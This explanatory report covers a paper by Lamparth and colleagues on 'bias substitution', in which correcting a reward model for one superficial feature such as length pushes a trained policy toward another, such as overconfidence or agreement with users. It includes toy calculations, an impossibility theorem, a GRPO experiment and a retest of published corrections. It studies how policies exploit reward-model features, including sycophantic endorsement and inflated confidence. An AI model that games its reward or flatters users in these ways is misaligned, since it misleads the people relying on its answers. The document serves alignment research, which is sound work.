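BiasReducer's developers trained policies on their edited scores and checked the length and quality of the answers. A correction could pass that check and still change the policy in another way, for instance by making it sound too certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where a developer suppresses one superficial feature, training pushes the policy towards another, and true quality does not improve. In a May 2026 paper, they consider what evidence would rule this out.

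Developers usually test a correction on answers from a fixed benchmark, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench, but in training the policy writes the answers itself. If a developer fits a correction so that score and length are unrelated on the benchmark, the correction will pass a test for that relation on the same benchmark almost by construction. Passing that test doesn't show what a policy will write once length is no longer rewarded.

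### How removing one reward can increase another feature

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 0.5 for a confident one, and β is 0.5. The ideal policy multiplies the starting share of each kind of answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. The table gives the resulting shares in per cent, first with both rewards and then with only the reward for confidence.

| Kind of answer | Starting model | Both rewards | Confidence reward only |
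|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| Short, confident | 30 | 14 | 48 |
| Long, hedged | 40 | 49 | 24 |
| Long, confident | 10 | 34 | 16 |
| All long answers | 50 | 83 | 40 |
| All confident answers | 40 | 47 | 64 |

Removing the length reward cuts the share of long answers from 83 to 40 per cent, as intended. It also raises the share of confident answers from 47 to 64 per cent, even though the reward for confidence stays at 0.5. In the starting model, 60 per cent of short answers are confident, compared with 20 per cent of long ones. The length reward had therefore unintentionally favoured hedged answers, which partly hid the effect of the confidence reward.

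This happens only because length and confidence are correlated in the starting model. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of answers are confident whatever their length. The starting probabilities are then a product of one factor for length and one for confidence. Since the two rewards add up, e^(r/β) is also such a product, and so is the ideal policy. Confident answers make up 64 per cent with or without the length reward, while long ones fall from 88 to 50 per cent. If the long answers are the more confident ones (60 per cent, against 20 per cent of the short ones), removing the length reward lowers the share of confident answers from 77 to 64 per cent. (If the reward for confidence itself depended on length, confidence could shift even without a correlation.)

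In real answers, length can be correlated with agreement, so a penalty on length could favour agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. The researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured agreement by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts instead, so the association depends on the measure used.

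### What a correction can do

The paper classifies a correction by comparing the ideal policy under the corrected score with the ideal policy under the original score. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether the average level of any other superficial feature changes.

| True quality | Other superficial features unchanged | Another superficial feature changes |
|---|---|---|
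| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

With the same reward model and the same correction, the example can fall in different cells of the right-hand column, depending on whether long or short answers are more often correct. Suppose true quality is the share of correct answers, and the reward model cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. If 70 per cent of long answers and 50 per cent of short ones are correct, removing the length reward lowers the share of correct answers from 67 to 58 per cent, which is harmful substitution. If the two rates are reversed, the share rises from 53 to 62 per cent, which is a contaminated success.

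### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

The impossibility theorem generalises this. For any β above zero, there are four starting models that each lead to a different outcome (success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection), even though the test answers, reward model, correction, true reward and list of features are the same. Any score calculated from the test answers is therefore the same in all four cases. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates, style-controlled accuracy, correlations with length, and even a score that uses the true quality of every test answer.

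The proof describes an answer by three numbers, which one can read as its length y₁, confidence y₂ and quality y₃:

true reward: y₃
original score: y₁ + y₂ + y₃
corrected score: y₂ + y₃

In the test answers, the three numbers are independent and follow standard normal distributions. In the starting models they also have mean 0 and variance 1, but length correlates with confidence (ρ₁₂) and with quality (ρ₁₃) to different degrees. If a starting model has covariance matrix Σ and the score is c · y, the ideal policy is a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean Σc/β. Dropping y₁ from the score then changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average quality by −ρ₁₃/β. With β at 0.5, suitable values give all four outcomes:

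| ρ₁₂ (length and confidence) | ρ₁₃ (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the harmful substitution row, which makes the row an odd example of pressure moving onto confidence. It still qualifies because the definition counts any change in another superficial feature, in either direction. Setting ρ₁₂ to −0.5 makes confidence rise instead, and the proof still works.

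The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the starting model's answers (the proof cuts off the normal distributions far from zero), that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, and that training reaches the ideal policy.

More important, it shows only that a fixed test set can't identify the outcome in some cases. Benchmark scores could still be quite informative in most. Lamparth and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. When the other reward models served as the standard of quality, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO.

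The proof also needs test answers that differ from what the starting model would write. If the starting model wrote the test answers and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample contains too few of them.

A matching theorem states what evidence is enough: answers from the policies optimised on the original and corrected scores, the true quality of both sets of answers, and a list of superficial features to compare. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem also covers DPO because it compares two policies regardless of how they were trained. Developers can use it to decide what to measure, but it doesn't show how to measure true quality, which is the hardest part.

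### A length penalty in GRPO

To look for substitution in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They took scores from one of the newer Skywork reward models and subtracted a length penalty:

reward = score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8) with four random seeds each, for 600 steps per run. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection. On TriviaQA, each model also stated the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the TriviaQA answers with the reference answers.

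| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after the user objects (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

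With the stronger penalty, answers became 17 per cent shorter than without a penalty and the model's stated confidence rose, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Neither MMLU accuracy nor the model's tendency to give in to the user changed significantly. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers classify the result as harmful substitution. They suggest the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models tend to score lower anyway.

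The evidence that the format penalty damaged content is stronger than the evidence that it moved pressure onto confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points come from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A model can express more confidence without getting fewer answers right, so the rise in confidence doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the new policy's answers. They also did not count refusals, which would lower TriviaQA accuracy too, though they think an increase is unlikely.

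The evidence also comes from a single small policy, with one reward model and one set of prompts. The four runs at λ = 8 varied a good deal, and the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29 to 52 per cent. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, gives some support from larger models. It applied the same kind of penalty in PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not compare how often they occur with and without the penalty.

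Another objection is that the penalty was too strong for the problem. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points. Yet there was little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens and this reward model already penalises verbose solutions in mathematics. The milder penalty brought the average back to 188 tokens, close to the original 192, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy that came with it could have been due to chance. The clear damage appeared when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. So the experiment shows that standard tools can produce this kind of failure, but it is poor evidence about how often a well-chosen correction would.

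### Retesting published length corrections

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes the length regression that *One Bias After Another* compared with its projection. The method fits a smooth curve of score against length over many answers, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. In the paper's tests, this improved RewardBench results by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models and raised the length-controlled win rates of policies trained on the corrected scores.

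A curve fitted across prompts can misrepresent the effect of length within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words, which both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words, which both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.01 points per word. Subtracting that line from the scores puts the longer answer to each prompt about 0.2 points behind the shorter one, so best-of-n sampling would now favor shorter answers.

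Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the calibration to five reward models and had each choose among 64 answers per prompt. When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the correlations within prompts, before and after the correction. The win rate compares the corrected model's choices with the original model's, at equal length.

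| Reward model | Correlation with length, AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Correlation with length, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
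| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

After the correction, the four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The difference may arise because harder mathematics problems get longer answers and lower scores, which would tilt the fitted curve the other way.

The effects on quality were mostly small. Two win rates fell significantly below 50 per cent and two rose significantly above it, all by less than two points. The largest loss was 3.6 points of GSM8K accuracy, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The researchers used the method at its default strength, although users can adjust it for each reward model.

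The null-space projection from *One Bias After Another* did better, with AlpacaEval win rates between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent for four of the five models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B the rate was 46.2 per cent, worse than the calibration's. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer co-wrote both the projection paper and the retest, so an independent comparison would be useful. The retest measured no features other than length, so it can't show whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution.

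### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to certify a success as they define it.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, including the two corrections in the retest and length-regularised DPO. At one setting of β, length-regularised DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries dropped from about 56 to 45 per cent. Its developers called the difference statistically insignificant, but by the survey's estimate it is significant. Twelve works, including ODIN, showed that the corrected policy was better on some measure but did not track a stated list of other superficial features. A few of these reported length, and one also reported refusals. The other thirteen did not separately measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.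 No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

This finding concerns missing evidence, so the twelve corrections that improved their policies may well have removed the bias rather than moved it. Even if some of them moved part of the bias, users still get better answers on the whole.

### Prompts that call for longer answers

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu et al., 2025) examined prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of its figures, balancing the training data for length and separating length with a second head each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy, with balancing lowering it by 3.2 points.

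The damage carried over into training. After training with the balanced reward model, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198. GPT-4o preferred them to the uncorrected policy's answers in 25 per cent of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's in 45 per cent. GPT-4o may have marked some answers down just for being short, but the drop to well below the starting length suggests that the correction went too far.

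The policy trained with Bu and colleagues' own reward model, which adjusts the weight of length to the prompt, won 37 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained with the uncorrected model and lost 28 per cent. Its answers were shorter, averaging 228 tokens against 261, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the win. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers tracked no superficial feature besides length.

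These results complicate the classification of outcomes, which uses averages over all prompts. A correction can improve the average by removing padding from most answers while also removing necessary detail from a few. Results for prompts that need long answers should therefore be reported separately.

### A protocol for testing corrections

Any test of substitution checks a chosen list of features, so it will miss any feature the policy exploits that is not on the list. An automated search by Zifan Wang and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that the reward model from the GRPO experiment favours triple spaces between words, a feature few people would have thought to include. Such searches can suggest additions, but even a long list can only support the claim that none of the listed features took over. Comparing averages can also miss changes, because the average may not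 move if half the answers become more confident and half less.

The protocol that Lamparth and colleagues recommend comes down to these steps:

1. Before the test, list the superficial features to track. The list should include at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and preferably formatting and hedging.
2. Choose a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's criteria. A judge that applies the same criteria could reward the same faults.
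3. Optimise one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, from the same starting model and with the same settings. Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper but cruder substitute for training.
4. Compare the two policies' answers for quality and for every listed feature, with margins of error. For best-of-n, also measure the link between score and feature within each prompt.
5. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family. If the correction was fitted to data, fit it again to data from another source, such as human labels instead of a language model's, because the outcome can depend on that choice.
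6. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a smaller spread acts like a stronger KL penalty.
7. If quality does not improve, try the correction at partial strength. If some partial strength beats no correction at all, the full version was simply too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful.

By default, the paper treats a change as real when it exceeds the noise in the experiment, so other features are more likely to appear unchanged in a study with few runs. Tracking many features creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent features and the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will seem to change by luck. Developers can reduce both problems by deciding in advance how large a change in each feature would matter and running enough seeds to detect it.
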